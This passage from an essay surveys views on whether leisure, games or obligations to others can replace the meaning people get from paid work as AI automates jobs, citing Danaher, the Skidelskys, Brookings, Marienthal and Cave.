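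John Danaher goes further in *Automation and Utopia* (2019), arguing that most paid work is bad for people and that they should welcome its end. In his view, they could instead pursue skill and achievement in games, which have invented goals but still involve real effort and friendships. *Work, Play, Reality*, from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, is more skeptical that leisure can make up for lost chances to achieve something.

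Games such as marathons can provide challenge and company, but other people do not depend on the runner's effort. The refugees' experience suggests that being useful to their families matters, at least to men who expect to provide for them. But people can be useful without a job, for instance by looking after a grandchild or running a youth club. Rousse's argument therefore supports having obligations to other people more strongly than it supports paid employment.

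In *How Much Is Enough?* (2012), Robert and Edward Skidelsky define leisure as activity people do for its own sake, rather than as rest from work. By that definition, a carpenter who loves his trade may be at leisure while he works, but watching television because one is too tired for anything else may not count. The definition explains why the Skidelskys value leisure so highly, but it leaves out rest, which many tired people want most.

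People also differ greatly in what they get from their jobs. *Work and meaning in the age of AI* (2023), a Brookings paper, finds the link between work and meaning much less clear than people usually assume. A warehouse worker who stops working might lose only the pay and a few friends, while a surgeon might also lose a calling.

Asterisk's *After Work, We'll Have Each Other* cites eighteenth-century aristocrats as people who did not look to work for meaning. They had money, servants and friends with as much free time as they had, and their society admired them for not needing a job. The men of Marienthal also had such friends, but were poor and had not chosen to stop working.

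Cave accepts that losing a job causes financial and psychological pain under present conditions. He thinks a basic income would help but not be enough, so he also wants adult education, places where people can meet and more say for residents in how their neighbourhoods develop. Attitudes to work may also change, but Chan and colleagues expect them to change slowly, so an accountant who loses her job to AI in 2029 will probably still have neighbours who ask what she does for a living.
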